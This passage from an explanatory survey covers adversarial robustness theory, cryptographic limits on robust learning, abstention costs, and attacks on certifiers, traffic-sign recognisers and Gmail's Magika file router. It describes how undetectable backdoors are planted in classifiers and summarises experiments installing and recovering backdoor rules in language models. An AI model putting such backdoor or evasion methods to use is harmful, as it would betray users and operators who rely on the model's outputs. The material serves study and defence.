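Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent on each other. Etesami and colleagues extend their attack to dependent coordinates, but only if the later coordinates are chosen after the attacker changes an earlier one and depend on that change. This is true when people send messages in turn, but not for a finished photograph, whose pixels are already fixed. The attacker would also need random completions of partial photographs and the true label of each, which might require a person to look at them all.

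Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether photographs are concentrated despite the dependence. They mention that if a smooth image generator turns Gaussian noise into realistic images, a small change to the noise makes a small change to the image, so vulnerability in the space of noise might carry over to images.

The smallest distance between classes that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 is nearly seven times the usual test budget. If this also holds for new images, CIFAR-10 images as a whole can't be concentrated at that budget, because each class makes up a tenth of them and lies far from all the others. The images within a single class might still be concentrated around the errors in that class, which would be enough for an attacker to succeed.

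### Protection requires problems that are hard on average

For other distributions, attacks can be hard to find, as the constructions based on signatures show. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that any noticeable gap between information-theoretic and computational risk implies that some problems in NP are hard on average. Specifically, an efficient algorithm can then generate puzzles that almost always have a solution, but polynomial-time algorithms have only a negligible chance of finding one. The theorem assumes that training, drawing inputs and checking distances all take polynomial time.

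Consider again a classifier with a robust risk of 45% and a risk of 6% against polynomial-time attackers. The proof turns it into a source of hard puzzles in three steps:

1. Train the classifier, draw an input *x* with label *y*, and write a logical formula whose solutions are the successful attacks on *x*. This is possible because a computer can quickly check whether an attack succeeds. The formula has a solution 45% of the time, but a fast algorithm finds one at most 6% of the time.
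2. Combine many such formulas into one puzzle that requires solving 25.5% of them, halfway between the two risks. About 45% of the formulas have solutions, so the puzzle almost always has one too. But no fast algorithm can almost always solve it. If one could, an attacker could hide a formula at a random position among others and get it solved about a quarter of the time, well above the limit of 6%.
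3. Require solutions to many independent puzzles at once. Almost always, all of them have solutions, but the chance that a fast algorithm solves them all is negligible.

If attackers could quickly solve typical NP problems, they would find attacks about as often as attacks exist. Worst-case hardness, such as the NP-completeness that Marro and Lombardi proved, is not enough to protect a classifier.

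The constructions assume one-way functions, but the converse yields only a weaker kind of puzzle. With a one-way function, we can choose the solution first and compute the puzzle from it, so we know the answer. In the proof above, whoever generates the puzzle knows only that it probably has a solution. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness also implies one-way functions.

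### Either an attack or a defence

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Gluch and colleagues compare attackers and defenders with different amounts of computing power, measured by circuit size (the number of logic gates a party uses). The attacker may submit any input, with no perturbation budget, and whether the attack succeeds depends on that input's true label.

The defender must label every input and can also flag it as suspicious. A wrong label counts as an error even if the defender flags the input, so flagging is different from refusing. Flags serve to compare the attacker's inputs with natural ones. Without flags, an attacker could win by submitting bizarre inputs that no small circuit can label.

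A transferable attack is a single procedure that fools every defender up to a given size without seeing their models. Each defender mislabels many of the attack's inputs and flags them about as often as natural ones. An adversarial defence publishes a model that is accurate on natural inputs. Every attacker up to a given size then either causes few errors or submits inputs that the defence flags at a noticeably different rate than natural ones.

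Gluch and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable classification task has an attacker that fools all much smaller defenders, a defender that withstands all much smaller attackers, or both. If the larger party has size *S*, its opponents can have size up to about √S. For example, ignoring constants and logarithms, a party with 10¹⁸ gates defeats all opponents with 10⁹ gates. The task must be learnable by circuits slightly smaller than √S.

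If the learner reaches 1% error with 99% confidence, the theorem gives these guarantees:

| What exists | Errors on the attacker's inputs | Difference in flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable attack | At least 10% | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Adversarial defence | Less than 25%, or else the flag rates differ | At least 0.005 percentage points, if errors are not below 25% |

Gluch and colleagues call the result good news because it either provides a defence or shows that looking for one of that size is pointless. For a system that must act, however, the defence can be very weak. A flag doesn't give a car the correct label for a road sign, and the defence may mislabel every input the attacker submits, as long as the flag rates differ by 0.005 percentage points. Detecting such a small difference could take around a hundred million inputs.

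The proof sets up a game between all attackers and all defenders of size about √S. A defender's score is the probability of a correct label plus the difference in flag rates. If both sides may choose their circuits at random, von Neumann's min-max theorem implies that the game has a value, which is an average score that the defender can guarantee and the attacker can prevent the defender from exceeding. A nearly optimal random choice needs only about √S different circuits, each of size about √S. A single circuit that contains them all therefore has size about *S*, which is why the gap is quadratic.

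If the value is low, the mixture of attackers is a transferable attack. If it is high, Gluch and colleagues build a defence from the mixture of defenders. They publish an ordinary trained classifier *f* and use the mixture to decide what to flag. A private coin toss during training selects one of two rules:

- Flag an input if the mixture flags it.
- Flag an input if the mixture and *f* give it different labels.

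Suppose an attacker finds inputs that *f* mislabels. If the mixture labels them correctly, comparing its labels with those of *f* exposes the attack. If the mixture also mislabels them, its high score must come from its flags, so checking the flags exposes the attack. A coin flip decides between these two rules, and the attacker doesn't know the result.

Comparing labels works only because each input has exactly one correct label, so if two labels differ, at least one must be wrong. In a generative task, two different answers may both be valid. Gluch and colleagues' generative task, described earlier, has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic, under the same cryptographic assumptions. It remains open whether some classification task also has neither at a smaller gap, and whether every learnable generative task has one of the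 two at a larger gap.

They also give a classification task that has a transferable attack if secure public-key encryption exists. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier can get it by reading the unencrypted copy. The attacker encrypts a random bit and replaces the unencrypted copy with another random bit, chosen independently. A defender who can't break the encryption can't distinguish these inputs from natural ones, and mislabels about half of them. A defender with unlimited computing power would decrypt the bit and label every input correctly, so the attack works only against defenders with limited computing power.

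## Why might training fail to find a robust classifier that exists?

A robust classifier can exist for a task even though nobody can train it or run it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, and Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, separate several explanations for why trained classifiers are fragile:

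- No robust classifier exists for the task.
- One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
- One exists and the data are sufficient, but finding it takes too much computation.
- One exists, but it is too slow to run.

There may also be a fast training method that nobody has discovered. People quickly recognise most slightly altered images, so the more likely explanations for images are limited data, limited computation and undiscovered methods.

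### How much data does robustness need?

Robustness can require more data than ordinary accuracy. Bubeck and colleagues cite a task with two Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions whose centres are about √*d* apart. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands constant-sized ℓ∞ changes takes on the order of √*d* examples.

They also prove that the data requirement is often moderate. Suppose the learner has a list of *N* classifiers, and at least one has a robust risk of at most δ on each class. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest robust risk on the training examples. Its true robust risk is then probably at most δ + δ′, if the number of examples is at least about

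(δ + δ′)/δ′² × ln *N*.

With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and δ = δ′ = 1%, a constant multiple of about 140,000 examples is enough. But no computer could try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers, so a learner may have enough data to identify a robust classifier but be unable to find it.

This theorem is less reassuring for images. If a neural network can generate the images of each class, the bound on how many training images are needed grows with the network's parameter count times its number of layers. A network with 100 million parameters and 50 layers gives a bound in the billions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The number actually needed may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out Tramèr's view that a shortage of data is the main obstacle.

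### A task that takes too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task on which robust learning needs little data but enormous computation. They proved this for learners in the statistical query model, which choose a function of the input and label and receive its average over all inputs, with a small error, but never see individual examples. Most standard training methods fit this model, including gradient descent, because the gradient it follows is an average over examples.

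An input in this task is a list of *d* numbers that looks like Gaussian noise, and the label affects only *k* hidden directions. In a simplified version, inputs of class A take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability along each hidden direction. Inputs of class B take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal distribution, but every value in one is at least 0.73 from every value in the other. With 100 hidden directions, inputs from different classes are at least 7.3 apart in ℓ2, so anyone who knows the directions can build a classifier that withstands changes of up to about 3.6.

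A learner could still find the directions in this version by looking at fourth powers, which average 1 for class A and 3 for a normal distribution. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use slightly blurred distributions with more values, whose averages match those of the normal distribution for many more powers. A query then gives almost the same answer as it would for pure noise, unless it happens to fit the hidden directions, which are one of exponentially many possible sets.

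The task described so far is hard to learn even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding a number to each input, which is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this number, but an attacker with a budget above ρ can erase it, so learning a robust classifier still requires solving the original hard problem.

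A number of examples proportional to *d* contains enough information to find a robust classifier. But a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to find one, even if the answers are exponentially precise. Bubeck and colleagues believe that no efficient algorithm can find one, but they haven't proved it.

The classifier that exists is only modestly robust. It can withstand an ℓ2 change of any chosen constant size, or one that grows almost as fast as √(log *d*), where *d* is how many numbers the input contains. When *d* is 10,000, √(log *d*) is about 3, ignoring constants, while a typical input has a length of about 100.

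### Hiding the label with cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues extend the limit to every polynomial-time learner, under cryptographic assumptions. One of their tasks uses a pseudorandom function *F*, which has a secret key. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the outputs of *F* from random bits. Such functions exist if one-way functions do.

An input with label 0 is a 0 followed by an error-correcting encoding of the pair (*x*, *F*(*x*)), where *x* is a random string and *F*(*x*) is a bit computed with a secret key. An input with label 1 starts with a 1 instead, and the bit *F*(*x*) is flipped before encoding. Without an attacker, the first bit gives the label. A classifier that knows the key can ignore the first bit, decode the rest and check whether the decoded bit equals *F*(*x*), so it withstands changes to an eighth of the bits. A learner without the key can't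 predict *F*(*x*) for a new *x*, so an attacker who sets the first bit to 0 reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing.

The option to refuse doesn't help here. After the attack, an input with label 1 looks just like a clean input with label 0 to anyone without the key. A classifier that correctly labels a share *p* of clean inputs with label 0 will therefore mislabel about the same share of attacked inputs with label 1. If the labels are equally common, its robust risk with abstention is at least about

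½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = ½.

Degwekar and colleagues also construct a task whose robust classifiers are all too slow to run, by replacing *F* with a function that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing, even with advice prepared in advance. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the input and compute the function, but no efficient classifier can, however it was trained. This result needs no cryptographic assumption, but generating the inputs may also be slow. If one-way functions exist, the inputs can be generated quickly.

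### A task where refusing makes learning easy

Degwekar and colleagues consider another of their tasks more natural. It uses a random linear code, a set of bit strings, called codewords, in which adding any two bit by bit modulo 2 gives another codeword. Inputs with label 0 are codewords, and inputs with label 1 are codewords with every bit flipped. Without an attacker, a learner can work out the code from examples by solving linear equations, and can also generate new inputs of both classes.

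An attacker can defeat this method by flipping random bits. To tell the classes apart, the learner must then recognise codewords of a random code after some of their bits have been flipped. This problem is known as learning parity with noise, and cryptographers believe it is hard. The person who generates the code can also create a trapdoor, which is extra information that makes the problem easy when only a limited number of bits are flipped. With the trapdoor, a classifier for strings of *m* bits can withstand about √*m* flips, but an efficient learner can't find such a classifier without it. A classifier with unlimited computing power can withstand 0.1*m* flips. For 10,000 bits, that is about 100 flips with the trapdoor, ignoring constants, and 1,000 with unlimited computing power.

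Being able to refuse makes a large difference in this task. A learner that has worked out the code can refuse every input that isn't exactly a codeword or a flipped codeword. With a random code, inputs from different classes almost certainly differ in more than a quarter of their bits. An attacker who may flip a tenth of the bits can therefore force a refusal but not a wrong label.

### If robust learning is hard, cryptography follows

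Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no polynomial-time learner can find one, then one-way functions exist. If the task also has certain additional properties, it yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They call this a win-win result, since the outcome is either a robust classifier or new cryptography.

The proof applies the attack to random inputs from each class. The two resulting distributions must be very different, because a robust classifier can tell them apart. But no efficient algorithm with access to examples can tell them apart, because such an algorithm could be used to learn a robust classifier. An earlier theorem shows that any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function if both can be sampled efficiently.

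The converse uses a strong definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attack must defeat every efficient learner. The theorem doesn't apply if each learner is vulnerable to a different attack, or if harmful changes exist but are hard to find.

Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if ordinary image classification yielded public-key encryption. They therefore suggest that a fast training method probably exists for natural tasks that have robust classifiers. Their guess is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Most cryptographers already believe one-way functions exist, so deriving them from a task wouldn't produce a contradiction.

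The tasks are very artificial. Each contains an easily erased clue to the label, while the more robust evidence is hidden behind a code, a secret key or unknown directions. Photographs may also contain fragile clues, but their more robust evidence, such as the shape of a stop sign, isn't hidden in this way. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether natural distributions are also hard, and note that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

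### Boundary volume and learning from Gaussian inputs

When inputs consist of independent standard Gaussian numbers, a well-studied distribution, learning a robust classifier takes little more computation than learning an ordinary one. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan proved this in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026).

They measure fragility by boundary volume, the probability that a random input *x* lies within ℓ2 distance *r* of an input with a different label:

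Bdry_r(f) = Pr[ some *z* with ‖*z*‖ ≤ *r* has f(*x* + *z*) ≠ f(*x*) ]

Boundary volume doesn't depend on the true labels, and it is zero for a constant classifier. Robust risk is at most the ordinary error rate plus the boundary volume.

A classifier has boundary profile *K* if its boundary volume is at most *Kr* for every *r*. If the label depends only on whether one Gaussian number is positive, about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, and the volume never exceeds 0.8*r*. Lange and colleagues require *K* to be at least 1, so this classifier has profile 1. More complicated boundaries pass near more inputs:

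| Classifiers | Size of *K*, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| One flat boundary, or one ball | 1 |
| Intersections of *m* halfspaces | √(log *m*) |
| Any yes-or-no combination of *m* halfspaces | *m* |
| Convex sets in *d* dimensions | *d*^(1/4) |

Let opt_K be the lowest error rate of any classifier with profile *K*. The labels may be arbitrary, so opt_K needn't be zero. The theorem states that the algorithm outputs a classifier with an error rate of at most opt_K + ε and a boundary volume of at most a constant times *Kr*. Its running time is

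*d*^Õ(*K*²/ε² + *K*⁴*r*²/ε⁴),

where Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. If *Kr* is at most about ε, this simplifies to *d*^Õ(*K*²/ε²). The best known algorithm without a robustness guarantee has the same running time in this notation, and statistical query learners can't do substantially better. For larger *r*, the exponent grows.

Neither algorithm is practical. With *K* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, so an input of 100 numbers would take about 10²⁰⁰ steps. The theorem shows that robustness adds little to the already enormous running time in this setting.

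### A coordinate for distance to the boundary

The ordinary algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and outputs 1 wherever the polynomial is above a threshold. The polynomial can be accurate and still oscillate, which creates decision boundaries close to many inputs. The learner could penalise the polynomial for varying too much within distance *r* of each training input, but computing that penalty requires finding the polynomial's highest and lowest values in a ball, which is NP-hard.

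Lange and colleagues avoid this computation by adding a coordinate *a* to the polynomial. The new polynomial Q(*x*, *a*) approximates the label that *x* would have if the region with label 1 expanded by a distance *a*, or shrank if *a* is negative. Suppose the label is 1 for *x* ≥ 0 on a line. At *x* = 0.8, the label remains 1 whether the region expands or shrinks by 0.5. At *x* = 0.3, shrinking the region by 0.5 changes the label to 0, so changing the input by 0.5 could also change the label.

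The training data contain labels but no distances, so the learner has only Q(*x*, 0) to compare with the data. It obtains the rest by requiring that

‖∇ₓQ(*x*, *a*)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂*a*.

Raising *a* must therefore increase Q at least as fast as moving *x* in any direction can. Now take any *y* within distance *r* of *x*, and move in a straight line from (*x*, *r*) to (*y*, 0). The drop in *a* lowers Q at least as much as the change in *x* can raise it, so Q(*y*, 0) is at most Q(*x*, *r*). Starting from (*x*, −*r*) gives the opposite bound, and together they give

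Q(*x*, −*r*) ≤ Q(*y*, 0) ≤ Q(*x*, *r*).

Lange and colleagues call the range between the outer values the danger interval. If the threshold lies outside it, every input within *r* of *x* gets the same label. The learner therefore limits the average width of these intervals, so that a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 seldom falls inside one. All these requirements are convex, which makes a good polynomial much easier to find.

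The full algorithm allows small violations of the requirement on Q and smooths the polynomial with Gaussian noise, which leaves a small set of inputs without valid intervals. It then uses three thresholds in different strips of the input space to reach the stated error rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the method of adding a coordinate.

The Gaussian assumption excludes the hard tasks described above. Lange and colleagues extend the theorem to some other smooth distributions, if an additional assumption about polynomials holds. Without any assumption about the distribution, learning can take exponentially many examples. For instance, the inputs could be the codewords of a large error-correcting code, each with an arbitrary label. A robust classifier exists because the codewords are far apart, but the learner can't infer a codeword's label from the labels of others, so it has to see most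 of them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If the defender has someone else train the classifier, that person may plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The seller keeps a secret key, which they can use to get any application approved by changing a few of its details.

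They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove two main theorems, which differ in what the algorithm can access.

Assuming one-way functions exist, a trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier that a tester can't detect by submitting inputs and seeing the labels. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and it changes the original classifier's label if the signature is valid. Without the signing key, the tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

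If the original classifier was robust, some small change to any input will make the backdoored version misclassify it, but only the key holder can find that change efficiently. The backdoored version's robust risk is therefore 100%, while its risk against other polynomial-time attackers remains low.

The other theorem covers testers who can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which outputs the sign of

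Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws each *g*ᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and each *b*ᵢ at random, then fits the weights *w*ᵢ. A malicious trainer changes only the random draws, so that adding a secret key to *x* shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. Each cosine then changes sign, and so does the sum. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient tester can detect the difference between the two trainers' draws. For any constant *c* > 0, the key can be chosen to change at most about *d*^*c* of the *d* input numbers. With 10,000 numbers and *c* = ¼, that is about 10. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtraction.

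Undetectable backdoors also limit certificates. No valid certificate method can certify the backdoored network for a budget that covers the key. An efficient method can't distinguish this network from the honest one, so it must almost always fail to certify the honest network too, even if that network is robust. Certificates can still work for networks whose structure rules out such backdoors, for example by limiting sensitivity to every small change.

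The theorem doesn't show that someone can hide such a backdoor in a large network trained by gradient descent. It also requires control of the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that control over the labels of some training examples isn't enough. If training on labelled examples installs a secret rule for triggering the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to obtain. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule was easy both to install and to recover. Attempts to install or recover a cryptographically hard rule did no better than chance.

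### Repairing a classifier without finding the backdoor

A user can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse one such method, which averages the classifier's output over noisy copies of the input, much as randomized smoothing does. This protects against changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, but a malicious trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

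A trainer can also corrupt the labels of all inputs around a chosen target, so that nearly every noisy copy gets the wrong label. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, therefore query the classifier at random inputs that may be far from the target. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, they pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results. Each answer is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right at least about 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes errors very rare.

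The repair method requires the true labels to have a simple structure that connects distant inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for numerical labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for yes-or-no labels close to certain simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the supplied model that the user can't check, but they prove that no such method works for every distribution of inputs. The repaired model gives nearly the same outputs whether or not the original had a backdoor, but some of those outputs may be wrong. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have the required structure.

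Lange and colleagues' algorithm offers another way to repair a suspect classifier, by training a replacement. The user generates Gaussian inputs, labels them with the original classifier, and uses them to train a new one with a small boundary volume. This limits how often a small change to an input can alter the output, whatever the original contained. The replacement keeps most of the original's predictions if the original was close to a classifier with a small boundary profile.

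*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that can query a classifier and draw inputs from the distribution on which it will run, without assuming a particular distribution. The algorithm either outputs a robust classifier that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs, or rejects the original as too risky to use. According to the abstract of their talk at STOC (2026), a theoretical computer science conference, it must accept every classifier with a small decision boundary. How closely the new classifier matches the original depends on the size of that boundary, and arbitrarily close agreement also requires the boundary to be smooth.

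This rejection happens before anyone uses the classifier, so the method also suits systems that must label every input. However, Lange and colleagues report that the repaired classifier's guaranteed radius is smaller than the original's by a factor of about √*d*. They also report that, apart from logarithmic factors, this loss is unavoidable without assumptions about the distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the factor is about 55, so a classifier that was robust to changes of size 1 would keep a guarantee only for changes of up to about 0.02.

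## What should an operator do when a system must act on every input?

Even when a classifier can refuse to label an input, the system that uses it must still act. If a car's traffic-sign classifier refuses, the car may brake, keep its speed or hand control to the driver. A mail service may block a suspicious attachment or deliver it anyway. The operator therefore decides what the system does after a refusal, even if nobody documents that decision.

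*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) divides these fallbacks into two groups. Some keep the system running but do the task less well, such as a simpler and more robust model, hand-written rules or a constant label. Others maintain quality but require more time or money, such as a slower and more precise certifier, a human reviewer or a halt.

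If the fallback is a program that labels the same input, then it and the classifier together are still a classifier that never abstains, and they face every limit that applies to such classifiers. More computation helps only with limits that come from insufficient computation. To overcome the other limits, the fallback needs information that the classifier lacked, for example from a second sensor, a later image or a person who knows the road.

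### When is refusing worth its cost?

In the earlier example with 100 attacked inputs, the abstaining classifier mislabels 15 and refuses 23. Suppose the best available non-abstaining classifier mislabels 30. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs *c*, the abstaining classifier is cheaper when

15 + 23*c* < 30,

which means *c* < 15/23, or about 0.65. Refusing pays only if a refusal costs less than about 65% of an error.

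The value of *c* has to include the fallback's own mistakes. The table gives three possibilities.

| What follows a refusal | Cost per refusal | Total for 100 attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who errs 10% of the time and whose time costs 0.05 | 0.15 | 18.5 |
| The label "stop", which is wrong for 19 of the 23 | 0.83 | 34 |
| The label "stop", if a needless stop costs only 0.2 | 0.17 | 18.8 |

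Without refusals the total is 30, so defaulting to "stop" is either worse than never refusing or almost as good as a human reviewer, depending on how much harm a needless stop does. That harm may be small on an empty street and large on a motorway. An operator can't tell whether "stop" is a good default from robust accuracy alone.

### Chow's rule

The classic analysis of refusals assumes there is no attacker. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on the trade-off between errors and refusals. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of *c*. If the most likely label is right with probability *p*, outputting it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so Chow's rule is to refuse when *p* < 1 − *c*.

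With *c* = 0.65, the rule is to refuse only when the most likely label has a probability below 35%. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so refusing is never worthwhile when *c* is above 0.5.

Under attack, refusing can be better than guessing even if each refusal does more harm than that. Suppose both classifiers in the example mislabel the same 15 inputs. The non-abstaining one then makes its other 15 errors on the 23 inputs that the abstaining one refuses, so it is wrong on 65% of them. With two labels, a classifier that estimated the probabilities correctly would not be wrong this often, because swapping the labels would do better. But an attacker who knows the classifier picks the inputs on which it fails, and would pick different ones if the operator swapped the labels.

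An attacker can also make a network very confident in a wrong label, and a confidence threshold then lets the error through. Chow's rule also treats *c* as a constant, but in practice *c* may be far higher for the thousandth refusal in an hour than for the first, because the reviewers are busy.

Mao studies a more general problem in which the system can choose among several experts, such as larger models or people, each with its own cost. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a larger model errs on 10% of a certain kind of input and costs 0.05 to run, and a person errs on 2% and costs 0.3. The average total cost is then 0.15 for the larger model and 0.32 for the person, so the system should keep the original label only if that label is at least 85% likely to be right.

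### Most inputs are not attacks

The break-even refusal cost, *c* = 0.65, applies to attacked inputs. Suppose that on 100 clean inputs the non-abstaining classifier makes 5 errors, while the abstaining one makes 3 and refuses 6. Abstaining is then better on clean inputs only if *c* is below one third. If 1% of inputs are attacked, then out of 10,000 inputs the abstaining classifier avoids 213 errors and makes 617 refusals, so the overall break-even value of *c* is about 0.35. An operator with *c* = 0.5 would benefit from refusals during an attack but lose overall.

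According to *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021), a two-class classifier that can abstain can become more robust only by performing worse on clean inputs, no matter how the designer chooses which inputs it refuses. An operator who expects attacks to be rare but disastrous may still accept that loss, but must then weight a wrong label under attack more heavily than an ordinary error.

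### Attackers who want a refusal

Some attackers gain when a classifier refuses to decide. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that tries to certify each decision of its malware detector and sends uncertified apps to human reviewers. If an attacker hides a trigger in a software library that many developers use, all of those developers' apps fail certification at once, the reviewers can't keep up, and updates stop. In another example, a sticker on a road sign makes every passing self-driving car hand control to its driver.

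Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost per input as

cost of the model + *a* × cost of the fallback,

where *a* is the share of inputs refused. They estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model. If the model costs 1 unit and a review costs 1,000, a refusal rate of 1% gives an average cost of 11, and a rate of 60% gives 601. For fallbacks that do the task less well, the average quality falls in a straight line as *a* grows.

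Lorenz and colleagues tested such attacks on networks with certificates, using a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of the image as the trigger. In the weaker version, the attacker can't control the training but can add examples to the training data. They added 1% more images, each with the square and a random label. A network trained on these has no consistent label to learn for images with the square, so its scores for different labels end up close together and the certifier can't prove that the label is constant.

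With a training method designed for certification and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the certified share of German traffic sign images with the square fell from 83.0% to 40.8%. A system that refuses everything it can't certify would then refuse 59% of these images instead of 17%. The certified share of ordinary signs was still 82.2%, so a tester who didn't know about the square would notice almost nothing.

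In the stronger version, the attacker trains the network, as a supplier might, and directly penalises certificates on images with the trigger, a square. On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.05, the network had certificates for 94.1% of ordinary images but for none with the square. A system that refused uncertified inputs would therefore have rejected every image with the square, even though the network labelled 98.6% of them correctly (an average over networks trained for different budgets).

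In their abstract, Lorenz and colleagues attribute a drop of up to 95 percentage points to poisoning 1% of the data, but their detailed results show a drop that large only when the attacker controls the training. They also give two figures for what seems to be the same experiment with 1% poisoning. The certified share fell from 88.3% to 3.5% according to one and to 15.6% according to the other, which is a large drop in either case.

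Three existing defences against backdoors did little. Two look for signs that the trigger pushes images towards one label, which this trigger doesn't do. The third removes inactive neurons. After it removed three quarters of those in one layer, the certified share on images with the square was still only 38.0%.

An attacker may not need access to the training. The MNIST tests of CCAT showed that tiny changes to an input can make some defences refuse almost everything.

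Lorenz and colleagues recommend a fallback that can handle the system's full load, not just the share of inputs refused in ordinary tests. They also recommend that designers avoid refusals where they can and otherwise look for a guaranteed upper limit on how often an attacker can force one. Few operators could afford enough human reviewers for every input, so most would need an automatic fallback behind the human one to meet the first recommendation. Limiting how many reviews each sender can use would also help, though not against a trigger in a shared library.

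### Traffic signs: many images before one decision

A car has to act by the time it reaches a sign, but until then it can ignore any number of doubtful images of the sign. In the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared on the display only when the car was passing the sign.

The cars use this time by remembering signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still registered the sign.

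Memory can't fully explain why most attacks failed. All six attacks failed on the model that didn't store the signs it detected. The only two successful attacks were on the stop-sign recognition of a model that did store stop signs, and no attack worked on that model's speed-limit recognition. Wang and colleagues couldn't examine the software, so the reasons for these differences remain unknown.

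The same memory favours attackers who fake signs over those who hide them. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference for one published pair of attacks on research models. When the attacker knew the model, hiding a sign from a system with memory succeeded 45.1% of the time, and making a false one appear succeeded 87.6% of the time. When the attacker had to design the attack on a different model, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%. These rates are calculations, not road-test results, and the tests on real cars covered only hiding.

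The operator's choice of rule therefore decides which attack is easier. An attacker who wants one sign read as another needs to fool the classifier only at the nearest point if later readings replace earlier ones, and only at the farthest point if they don't. Requiring readings from several distances to agree would remove both shortcuts, but the system would miss more real signs. A map of known signs would add information that a sticker can't change. It couldn't have influenced these tests, because the researchers put up their signs on the roof of a car park.

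### Malware: the part that can't refuse

Gmail's malware scanning includes a classifier that must always output a label. Running every scanner on every attachment would take too long, so a small network called Magika identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, not the scanners. A malicious PDF sent to a scanner for Windows programs is likely to go undetected.

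Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, and Google had published the same network that it used in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues used the network's gradient to choose which bytes to change, and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misclassify 90% of files of seven common types. With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. To do this, they also had to remove the file's extension and get past older file-type checks.

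Several standard defences helped only a little:

- Retraining the network with different random numbers cut the success rate at 10 bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained several networks of their own regained most of the loss.
- Secretly changing which parts of the file the network reads also failed against attackers who trained enough networks.
- Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on clean files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%.

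The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally has at least ten. Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 networks with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

This defence uses part of a cipher but doesn't have a cipher's security. Full AES makes the output look random, so a network couldn't learn from it, and accuracy already drops noticeably with a few more rounds. Nobody has proved that the one-round version is hard to defeat. The only evidence is that it survived the attacks Nasr and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed. The number of changed bytes is also a weak limit on real attackers, because most common file formats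 have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start.

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make sure the router was no longer the weakest part of the system. This is a reasonable goal for a component that must always answer and has other defences around it.

### Malware: treating a refusal as a detection

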